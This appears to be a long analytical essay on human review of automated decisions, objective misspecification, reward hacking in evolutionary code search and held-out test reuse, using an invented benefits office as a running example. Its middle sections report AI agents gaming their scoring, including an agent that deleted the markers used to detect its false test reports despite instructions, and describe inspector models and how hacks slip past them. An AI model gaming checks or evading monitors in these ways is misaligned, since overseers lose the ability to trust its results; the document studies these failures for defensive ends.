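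Green's second charge is that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, the risk tool that Rudin criticised, provided they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. He thinks an agency that trusts a program only if people often override it should improve the program or stop using it.

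Green opposes removing the reviewers and letting programs run alone. He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, the agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm proves in rigorous, public tests.

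| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and an algorithm to work together, it must also show that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments with laypeople, then experiments with the officials who would do the job, before the system is used on real cases. The agency would have to keep monitoring once it is in use. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed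 the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

In the invented office, a tested program could count the days since a deadline alone because that needs no discretion, but judging good cause needs a lot, so Green would by default leave it to a person. He is therefore closer to those who want a person in every decision than his paper's title suggests. He objects to using people as quality control for a program that should not be making the decision.

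His proposal should have to meet his own standard of evidence, since a council's approval can be as nominal as a caseworker's signature.

### Who takes the blame

A person who signs a decision is supposed to answer for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a danger in this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system.

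Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the March 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel and had to be ready to brake at any moment, without touching the controls. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person needs to react.

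Chiodo and colleagues write that criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, and they fault the law for not holding the company to account. The driver bore some blame for looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, but the company had designed a job that required constant attention and gave the driver nothing to do.

Green gives the example of a man whom Detroit police arrested because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the people who had used it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

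People in such a position may not feel responsible either. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched over a simulated delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. The screen always showed six possible actions, but participants could choose from all six, or from only four, two or one, depending on their group. They could also reject every action, which they did in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those in the other groups, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other.

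Two options were therefore enough to preserve a sense of responsibility, at least among laypeople in a simulation without real consequences. This is a problem for supporters of human review, because the restrictions improved accuracy only when they left a single action. A designer who cares mainly about safety might give the overseer no real choice and still record their name. Faas and colleagues warn against this and against fake choices, in which the alternatives shown could never solve the problem.

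### Gates, switches and questions

The dispute arises partly because people use the phrase "a person in the loop" for very different jobs. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort these jobs by what happens if the person does nothing. They compare a person in the loop to a gate, since no decision comes out without them, and a person on the loop to a switch, since decisions come out unless they step in. In the invented office, a caseworker acts as a gate if refusal letters wait for a signature, and as a switch if letters go out after 48 hours unless the caseworker stops them.

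Their definition of human oversight requires an overseer who has been systematically prepared for the role and is in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. Someone who signs every letter without reading it is in the loop but does not meet this definition.

Baum and Laux conclude from this that Article 22 of the GDPR, read naturally, requires a gate, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which calls for a working switch. Such a switch may protect claimants better than an empty gate. The same person can do both jobs, but someone who helps to run a process may be too involved in it to criticise it. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second overseer, independent of the first, who looks for patterns across many decisions.

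Chiodo and colleagues sort the jobs by how far a person can affect the computation. They use an idea from computability theory, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts only if different answers can lead to different outputs. Write *x* for the case, *t* for the program's calculation and *r* for the person's response. There are then three types of set-up:

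- In trivial monitoring, the output is *t*(*x*), and the person can only let it through or stop it.
- In endpoint action, the output is *r*(*t*(*x*)). The program prepares the material, and the person's one answer is the result.
- In involved interaction, the program asks a question, uses the answer to form the next question, and may do this any number of times before it produces an output.

The two papers can classify the same caseworker's job differently. Suppose the caseworker can only sign a refusal or decline to sign it. For Baum and Laux, this person is in the loop, because no letter goes out without the signature. For Chiodo and colleagues, the job is trivial monitoring, the weakest type, because the caseworker can stop the answer but not change it. But if the office pays the claim whenever the caseworker declines to sign, the caseworker's response determines the result, and the job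 probably counts as endpoint action. To tell what kind of review it has, an office therefore needs to know what happens after a caseworker declines to sign.

What people do in practice may also differ from what a set-up formally allows. Chiodo and colleagues describe SCHUFA's scoring as a weak form of endpoint action that the Court treated as trivial monitoring. The banks were free to lend to people with low scores but almost never did.

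Chiodo and colleagues want the law to encourage involved interaction. A program in the invented office could ask the caseworker whether the claimant gave a reason for the delay, then whether any document supports it, then whether an earlier claim is relevant. Each question would show what the program was working on and let the caseworker add facts missing from the file. But a long exchange makes it harder to say whose contribution caused a wrongful refusal. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants a person both to give the reasons and to answer for the result.

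Their argument is also theoretical. It shows that a person who answers more questions can influence the output in more ways, but not that the output will be better. A caseworker with worse judgement than the program could do more damage with ten answers than with one.

### Whether better review would answer Green

Defenders of review can fairly reply to Green that the failures of badly designed review don't show that all review must fail. Chiodo and colleagues attribute most failures to poor integration of people and machines. The causes they list are faults in the machine, bad workflows, bad interfaces, human weaknesses such as fatigue, and outside pressure. The invented office chose to allow two minutes for each claim. It could allow 20 and ask the caseworker for a provisional decision before showing the program's answer. Green calls the second change promising and says that how far review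 can improve is an open empirical question.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues for looking beyond the single reviewer because the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. In her view, professionals develop expertise by working with others, so it suffers when a confident score makes them less likely to ask a colleague. In the invented office, ten caseworkers might each see one odd refusal of a prisoner's claim and ignore it. If they talked over lunch, they might realise there were ten, and if they knew the engineer, they could get the evaluation function changed.

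This is plausible, and it would connect case review to control over the objective. But Banks's short essay is theoretical and does not test whether offices with better relationships correct more wrong decisions. One study she cites found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. This is a concern for chatbots, but it has little bearing on a program that returns only "pay" or "refuse".

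If defenders of review blame every failure on how the review was designed, no evidence could ever count against review, so they need to say in advance which designs should work. Green's rule about the burden of proof is a reasonable way to require this. It lets an office rely on reviewers once the office has shown that they correct wrong decisions, and defenders can accept it without giving up anything important.

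Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its owners could cite the reviewers in its defense. Better design cannot answer this objection, and he is probably right about the political effect. But any safeguard that works would have the same effect, including a better evaluation function, and approval by an elected council would presumably give a bad program more legitimacy than a caseworker's signature would.

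Some people would want a hearing even if it corrected no errors, because they think the state owes one to anyone whose payments it stops. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute this view. They would still care whether the caseworker has the power and time to change the result, because a caseworker who lacks either cannot help the claimant.

### When search keeps replacing the program

None of these writers discusses an office that runs a new search every few weeks and replaces its program each time, so the consequences can only be inferred. The most likely one is that reviewers lose much of what they have learned about the program's faults. Suppose one fault affects 1% of disputed claims in the invented office, and ten caseworkers share the 500 monthly claims equally. A caseworker probably has to meet the fault at least twice to notice a pattern. The chance of that is about 9% in a month,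 when a caseworker reads 50 claims, and about 98% over a year with the same program. If the office replaced the program every month, most caseworkers would not see the pattern before the program changed.

Green's institutional oversight would have a similar problem. Experiments showing that caseworkers catch the January program's mistakes are weak evidence that they would catch the February program's, which may be different. Repeating the experiments and the council vote every month would be slow and expensive. The office could instead ask the council to approve the evaluation function, the data and the deployment limits once, and to vote again only when one of them changed.

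Baum and Laux describe something close to this as anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before a system runs and revise them after seeing how it behaves. They expect it to still work for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to correct individual decisions. When programs are replaced often, this approach would move most of the control back to the objective and the limits, and the office would again depend on having thought of everything that matters.

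Frequent replacement of the program is less of a problem for hearings. The caseworker who asks about the landlord and the missing post can decide the claim afresh without knowing how this month's program works. Explaining the original refusal is harder. If a claimant lost in March and appeals in June, the office may have replaced the program three times since then, and it can give her the real reason only if it kept the March version and the facts that version used.

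## Can people write an objective that search will not exploit?

An office that replaces its program every month relies heavily on its evaluation function. Wang and colleagues say that before a run, people have to hand-design an evaluation function that no program can hack. Users often fail at the first attempt. Whether they can make the function unhackable by correcting it afterwards depends largely on what they can notice.

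### Why search finds gaps

An evaluation function can contain a loophole or omit something that people value, and search exploits both kinds of gap. Bérczi notes in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the evaluation function measures. A point gained through a gap therefore counts as much as a point gained legitimately.

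The number of candidates makes even rare loopholes easy to hit. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 happens to exploit one. The chance that a run of *n* candidates includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The chance that at least one candidate contains the trick is about 1% for 100 candidates and 86% for the 20,000 that the invented benefits office pays for. A candidate with the trick gets a high score, so the search uses it as a parent and the trick passes to later candidates. Officials who wrote 20 rules by hand would almost certainly not find it.

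Researchers met this problem long before language models wrote the variants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, a repair system changed a faulty sorting program so that it returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a subtler "cheating phenomenon" in mathematical work with AlphaEvolve. One source was code that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if the code tests whether a curve stays above zero at 1,000 points, a program can score well with a curve that dips below zero between them. Even a small allowance for error can change the problem. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve,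 lets circles overlap by up to a millionth when a program packs them into a square. Wang and colleagues used the same allowance and had to shrink their circles slightly before the result counted under AlphaEvolve's strict rules.

### When the objective leaves something out

People can close a loophole once they have seen it, but an omission from the evaluation function is harder to deal with, because the program may be doing exactly what the function rewards. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved conditions under which such an omission must eventually do harm.

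In the paper's model, a state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*_L, and people's true utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever any attribute rises. Limited resources are expressed as a constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Once the limit is reached, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The system receives a proxy for *U* that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. Each attribute has a minimum value.

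The first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the system could still raise the proxy score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a scored one, so the process would not have settled.

Such an outcome may be acceptable if the floors themselves are acceptable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is not. For every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* must be compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*. If this condition holds, then for any *u*, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy by any method ends with true utility at or below *u*, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.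 If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this result.

Diminishing returns are often enough to satisfy the condition. Each further gain in a scored attribute is worth less or requires giving up more elsewhere, until the gain no longer makes up for what people lose.

Suppose the invented benefits office scores programs by money saved and leaves out hardship. Each refusal saves 1,000 euros. The program refuses the weakest claims first, so later refusals fall on people with better claims and less to live on. If officials had to put a price on the hardship, they would put it at 5 euros for the first refusal, 10 for the second and 5*k* for the *k*th. The total for *k* refusals is about 2.5*k*², and the true value of the program in euros is

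*V*(*k*) = 1,000*k* − 2.5*k*²

| Refusals a month | Money saved (the score) | Hardship (not scored) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 625,000 | −125,000 |

The score rises with each row of the table. True value also rises at first, so officials who checked at 200 refusals would conclude that their objective was good. A search that continues to the highest score produces a program that refuses all 500 disputed claims. The damage stops there only because the office has no more disputed claims to refuse. If the program could also cut payments already in progress, the loss would be larger.

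Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their example of a content recommendation system. The people in this example value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of these the designers scored.

The theorem does not specify when further optimization starts to do harm. It also assumes a system that optimizes its proxy to the limit, and a search that stops after 100 programs may never reach the harmful part of the table. So it gives no reason to think that every incomplete objective does harm in practice. But it does undermine the common reassurance that an objective which has worked so far will keep working when the search improves.

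An objective can also include everything that matters and still go wrong if it rewards a means as though it were an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except at an intermediate step, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a long time in a state with no reward, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, an office that gave its program a small credit for each document requested might end up with a program that kept requesting documents and rarely decided claims.

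### Why it helps to revise the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let a person look at the world at regular intervals and either supply a new proxy or switch the system off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system destroys a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something the proxy scores, and the only safe choice is to switch the system off at once. They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as this helps the scored ones.

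The person's task is then to score the attributes that matter most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by the sensitivity of each attribute,

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

which is the true value gained for each unit of scarce resources spent on it. If the proxy consists of the *J* most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy is a real gain as long as the world stays close to its present state. Once it has moved further, the person works out the sensitivities again and changes the proxy. Repeated revisions keep producing improvements until the top *J* + 1 attributes are equally sensitive, if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise.

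When the invented office refuses 100 applications a month, one more refusal saves 1,000 euros and causes about 500 euros of hardship, so scoring the program on money saved does no harm yet. At 200 refusals a month the two amounts are equal, and beyond that each extra refusal causes more hardship than it saves. Suppose a deployment limit stops the program from raising the monthly number of refusals by more than 40 from one month to the next. True value would go from 75,000 euros to 91,000, 99,000, 99,000 and 91,000 over the next four months. Officials who tracked true value would see it fall in the fourth month and could change the objective before much harm was done.

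Automated search moves quickly unless somebody slows it down. In this example, the first program it returned would refuse everyone. Officials can revise the objective between runs, before any program decides a live claim, but tests on past files reveal only what those files record. If nobody recorded whether claimants could pay the rent, the office could revise its objective every week and still leave hardship out.

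Another remedy the paper considers is to forbid the system from changing any omitted attribute. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, and if people also revise the proxy, the process converges on the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The office would have to guarantee that no program made hardship worse, and officials who could check that could probably include hardship in the objective.

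### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

The user study of AlphaEvolve by Bäuerle and colleagues shows what revising an objective is like in practice. The team spent nine months developing an interface with experts inside Google, then recruited 11 faculty members and senior researchers in mathematics from universities in the United States and Europe. They ranged from people who rarely wrote code to proficient programmers. In a 45-minute introduction, the team helped each participant formulate a first research question. Participants could then run any experiments they liked for three months, and they shared a discussion channel with the system's designers and with mathematicians on the development team.

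The participants created more than 2,300 experiments in combinatorics, geometry and probability, or about 210 each. After three to four weeks of use, the team interviewed participants for 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers independently coded the interview transcripts and the messages for recurring patterns, compared their codes and grouped them into themes. They used the experiment records as background to those themes.

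Bäuerle and colleagues call the main pattern *intentmaking*, the process of discovering and refining a goal by interacting with the system. Most participants began with a brief description and expected to correct it. An AI assistant turned the description into an initial program and an evaluation function, and the participant ran a short local test of both before starting a full run. One said it was easier to see what the assistant guessed and then fix it than to think the problem through first. A typical participant ran a series of brief experiments on one problem, making changes between them, and only later started runs that lasted several days.

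Participants seldom kept their first objective, and one exchange shows why. A participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. The score counted whole cuts, so it did not register partial progress. The participant asked about partial scores, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions and still favour complete ones. Partial credit helps a search make progress, but it is also a new proxy for the goal, and a badly chosen penalty would produce programs that are very good at slicing 99% of the edges rather than all of them.

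All this work did not stop reward hacking. In the most striking case, a candidate program created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it, so an evaluation function that checks the list's length gets whatever number the program supplies. Programmers writing ordinary code would not think to guard against this. Participants said that closing loopholes took a lot of effort.

The team added a critique agent, a language model that reads the set-up before the run and looks for patterns known to invite hacks. The AlphaEvolve team had collected these patterns during development and written them into the agent's prompt. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the agent was effective at finding common hacks in advance and that participants found it helpful. Hacks still commonly emerged during the runs. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." To deal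 with this, people launched an exploratory run, watched the scores and the mathematical objects it produced, and restarted with a changed objective.

The study is good evidence that experts can improve an objective by revising it, since several participants published new results. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), one of the resulting papers, still leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

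The study by Bäuerle and colleagues is limited evidence about oversight in general. It is qualitative, and they do not count the hacks or compare experiments with and without the critique agent. They also acknowledge that the evidence for their support tools is limited. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and were studying their own system. The participants had no strict budgets and could ask the system's developers for help.

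The study differs from the invented benefits office most in its subject, mathematics. A mathematician often knows roughly what answer to expect, and can check a proposed arrangement of points without trusting the program that found it. Officials cannot check in this way whether a claimant had good cause for being late. The study did not involve decisions about people, and its authors expect that fields whose results are harder to verify will need further research.

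It also found two practical problems that would matter more in a public office. Participants quickly built up dozens of slightly different experiments and struggled to tell them apart. When a participant asked the assistant to update a single function, the assistant sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. If the office's board approved an evaluation function in January, someone would have to check that the search in March still used it.

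### A perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Participants in the AlphaEvolve study found hacks by looking at results. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the score alone would have completely misled the researchers. Their system evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one experiment, they used it to reduce a fault in the language model behind the agents, which sometimes reported the results of tests it had never run. The scoring code detected such reports using markers that the agent's software inserted whenever a tool ran.

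One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the scoring code used to detect the fault, despite an instruction not to change them, and left the fault in place. The runner-up had made real progress but scored 1.67, so anyone choosing by score would have picked the first agent.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that hacking was more frequent when they left it visible. This is a problem for supporters of control through the objective, who want outsiders to be able to dispute the evaluation function. An office can publish the function and still keep it out of the search's prompts. But hiding the code did not prevent the hack here, so the office could not rely on that precaution.

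### Second agents that look for hacks

Some developers use another language model to inspect candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search system called Vesper that does this. After the evaluation function scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not let flagged candidates become parents, so a hack that the agent catches cannot spread to later generations.

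They tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best valid results are about 2.636. Without the second agent, runs with GPT-5.2-Codex, the stronger of two OpenAI models, produced scores above ten billion. When the second agent was included, it flagged 7.8% of that model's programs in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the model could also consult the history of earlier attempts. It flagged no programs from the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

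Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more and that detection becomes more necessary as models improve. They may be right, which would count against the hope that better models will solve the problem, but their evidence comes from two models, one task and two runs for each set-up. The percentages are not the second agent's error rates, and the paper does not report how many hacks that agent missed or how many honest programs it flagged. The second agent also ran on the weaker model, so a figure of 0% could mean that the weaker model never hacked or that the agent failed to recognise its hacks.

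The final results further weaken the case for detection. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from the runs without a second agent. In all four comparisons, the best remaining program was at least as good as the best one found with detection, partly because inspection used some of the budget. The one-line filter did as well as the agent because people knew roughly how high a program could score without a hack. In the invented office, a hack that raised the score from 88% to 91% would look like an ordinary improvement.

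*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a stricter version for training a model to do machine-learning tasks. The developers had caught their models randomly shuffling the sample answers and submitting them as a solution. They now have a second model inspect each program before it runs, and any program it flags scores −0.5 without being run.

A search can find hacks that an inspector of either kind misses. Suppose that 1,000 of the office's 20,000 candidates are hacks and the inspector catches 95% of them. The 50 that remain have inflated scores, so one of them may well win. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a team that used evolutionary search to look for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, with a second model scoring the responses. The search found prompts that also confused the scoring model, which then rated safe responses as unsafe. The team switched to a judge that compared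 responses with each other, which proved more resilient.

### Bugs that people notice

Many engineers would reply that all these hacks are ordinary bugs, since somebody found each one and most had a simple fix. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about what a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluation function did not check that a program kept the permitted number of items, and the search exploited this gap twice. The developers added a check, corrected the programs and reran the tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports program-repair cases. In one, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and in another, programs slept forever to stay within a limit on processor time. In every case, the researchers eventually got working programs by changing the scoring or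 forbidding certain behaviour.

The same collection shows that correcting an objective can create another way to exploit it. A researcher wanted simulated creatures to jump, so he first scored them on the height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored them on how far their lowest block rose from the ground. The next creatures had a heavy head on a long pole, and somersaulted so that the foot swung into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better, and he found out why only when he watched them.

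People noticed these hacks because the score was absurd or the behaviour was silly. A collection of anecdotes can include only the hacks that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed. Fixes may also be incomplete in ways that are easy to miss. In the memory study, OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers meant to show which code the model may rewrite, and its standard prompt did not mention them, so users who relied on those markers had less control than they thought.

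The reply is persuasive where people can check the result without using the evaluation function, as they can with a sorted list or a packing of circles, because a loophole there probably will not survive for long. The reply is much less persuasive for benefit claims. If a program in the invented office refuses people who would never appeal, the files show fewer disputes and the score goes up, with no crash or impossible number to reveal the problem. Only the claimants notice, and they have no access to the evaluation function. Testing the program on held-back claims would not reveal that hardship was left out, because those files leave it out too.

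### Measuring the gaps that remain

An office could estimate how many gaps its staff miss by planting some. An engineer who takes no part in the review would put 20 errors into the evaluation function, such as counting a claim as correct when the program returns no answer. Officials and a critique agent would then look for them separately, before and after a run. Finding 19 would support the view that hacks are bugs to be fixed much more than finding eight would. The errors must include omissions as well as coding mistakes, because a critique agent that works from known patterns will probably be better at finding coding mistakes.

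Two teams can estimate how many gaps remain that nobody planted by searching independently and comparing their lists. If one team finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. The estimate is probably too low, because a gap that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other.

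Researchers should test detectors on programs that people have labelled by hand, and report missed hacks and false alarms separately. They could run the same test on many tasks with models of different strength. If stronger models produce more hacks and inspectors miss the same share of them, more hacks will get through, and fixing bugs one at a time will not keep up.

None of this would show whether the objective omits something that nobody has thought of. For that, the office needs a measure that the search has no access to. Every quarter, a panel could choose 100 decided claims at random, interview the claimants and judge whether each decision was right and how it affected the household. Findings that improved along with the score through several revisions of the objective would be good evidence that revision works outside mathematics. If the score kept rising while the findings got worse,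 the office would be past the peak that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, and should stop the program before running another search.

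## Do held-back data still test a program after thousands of trials?

Few offices will interview 100 claimants every quarter, so most will rely on held-back data to find out whether the winning program is as good as its score. People make three choices about data: which cases to include, which to hold back, and which recorded outcome to treat as the truth.

A test can detect only the mistakes that its cases expose. If the invented benefits office has no claims on file from people without a fixed address, a program that refuses all such claims loses no points. A group can also be too small to affect the score much. If nine of 900 claims come from prisoners, a program that gets all nine wrong loses only one percentage point and may still get the highest score. The office could add more prisoners' claims and report the error rate for them separately.

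### When the recorded outcome is not the truth

The choice of which outcome to predict did serious harm in American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicted each patient's cost, which its developers used as a stand-in for need. But because access to care is unequal, less money goes to Black patients than to equally sick White patients. The program therefore gave Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients.

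The study by Obermeyer and colleagues covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Scores above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and scores above the 55th prompted a referral to the patient's own doctor. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

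Care for Black patients cost less per active illness than care for White patients, about $4,440 a year against $6,280. These figures are the average yearly cost per patient divided by the average number of active illnesses. Black patients had more active illnesses, 1.90 against 1.20, and a higher total cost, $8,442 against $7,540. Cost could look like a fair measure to a developer, who might have expected from the totals that a program based on it would favour Black patients.

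Testing the program against costs again on held-back data would not have revealed the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the program's scores with patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. They could do this because they had the program's inputs and scores, along with data on the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get such data for a commercial product.

The invented office has a similar problem with the "final outcome on file". Suppose 60 of its 900 past claims were wrongly refused and nobody appealed, so the files record the refusals as correct. A program that decided every claim correctly would score 93.3%, while one that repeated all 60 mistakes could score 100%. To fix this, the office would need people to decide at least a sample of the old claims again, without seeing the original decisions.

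### The luckiest of 20,000 programs

Now suppose the outcomes on file are right and all 20,000 candidates are truly 90% accurate. The office picks the one that scores best on 900 test claims. The standard error of a single program's score, a measure of how far luck typically moves it, is

σ = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 900) = 0.01

or one percentage point. A program chosen in advance would usually score between 88% and 92%. If the 20,000 programs made independent errors, however, the luckiest would score about 4 points above its true accuracy and look 94% accurate. The office would expect 30 wrong decisions a month among its 500 disputed claims and get 50.

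A common approximation for the gap between the best of *N* scores and the truth is

σ√(2 ln *N*)

For 20,000 programs the formula gives almost 4.5 points. This somewhat overstates the expected gap, which approaches the formula's value slowly from below as *N* grows.

| Programs compared on 900 claims | Approximation (points) | Expected gap for normally distributed errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
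| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 20,000 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The gap depends more on the number of test claims than on the number of programs. If the office used 3,600 test claims, the gap would halve to about 2 points. Cutting the search from 20,000 programs to 100 would only reduce it to 2.5 points.

The gap is usually smaller because programs from one search resemble each other. A child program that shares most of its parent's code gets most of the same claims right, so the chance variation in its score is mostly shared with its parent. Two programs that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of claims. If that figure were 95.5% for every pair, the correlation between their errors would be 0.75. The expected gap would then be multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), which halves it to about 2 points.

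Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this resemblance in 66 programs that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. On average, two of these programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) compares the first and final programs from 611 searches for machine-learning programs. The median gain was 3.21 points on the score that guided the search and 2.95 points on held-back data.

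An office can find out how much of its winning program's score is due to luck by running one test. Suppose it has sealed another 900 claims, which nobody has used to write, score or choose a program. The winner would get about 90 of them wrong, compared with about 54 for a program that is really 94% accurate. That difference is far too large to be chance, and the manager would learn before deployment to expect 50 wrong decisions a month.

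The office also needs a set of claims for choosing the final program, separate from the ones that guide the search. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, attributes the gap between search scores and test results partly to using one set for both jobs and partly to agents gaming the scores they report themselves. There is some evidence that using separate sets helps. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) describes a search for faster ways to state logic and scheduling problems to a solver. Choosing the final version on separate cases improved speed on held-back cases for every search strategy tested, though the experiments covered only eight problems and one language model.

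### Why a test wears out

If the winning program does badly on the sealed claims, its developers may be tempted to change something and try again. Suppose the invented office deploys any program that scores at least 92% on its 900 sealed claims. A program with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 2.3% chance of passing. If the office tests 30 such programs with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about half. An office that tested a new program on the same sealed claims every month would reach 30 tests in two and a half years.

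That calculation assumes the programs do not depend on earlier results. Reuse is worse when it is adaptive, meaning that people or a search use each result to decide what to try next. The programs then gradually fit the chance features of the test set. Mania and colleagues give the error in the scores of *k* programs on *n* cases as roughly √(ln *k* / *n*) for programs fixed in advance, and up to √(*k* / *n*) for programs chosen adaptively. For 100 programs and 900 claims, leaving out constants, these are about 7 and 33 percentage points. The second is a worst case, but a simple procedure can get surprisingly far towards it.

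Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random numbers to show that reusing held-back data can make a useless classifier look accurate. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-back cases, each with 10,000 attributes and a label unrelated to any of them, so no program could do better than 50% on new cases. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. Each attribute had a tiny accidental correlation with the held-back labels, and combining 500 of them raised the held-back score by 13 points.

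Their remedy is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, a procedure that gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-back data. The analyst submits a program, and the procedure compares the program's average results on the training data and the held-back data. If the two averages are close, the analyst gets the training figure and learns only that the held-back figure is similar. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-back figure with random noise added. The procedure also makes small random changes to the threshold to stop the analyst from working out its exact value.

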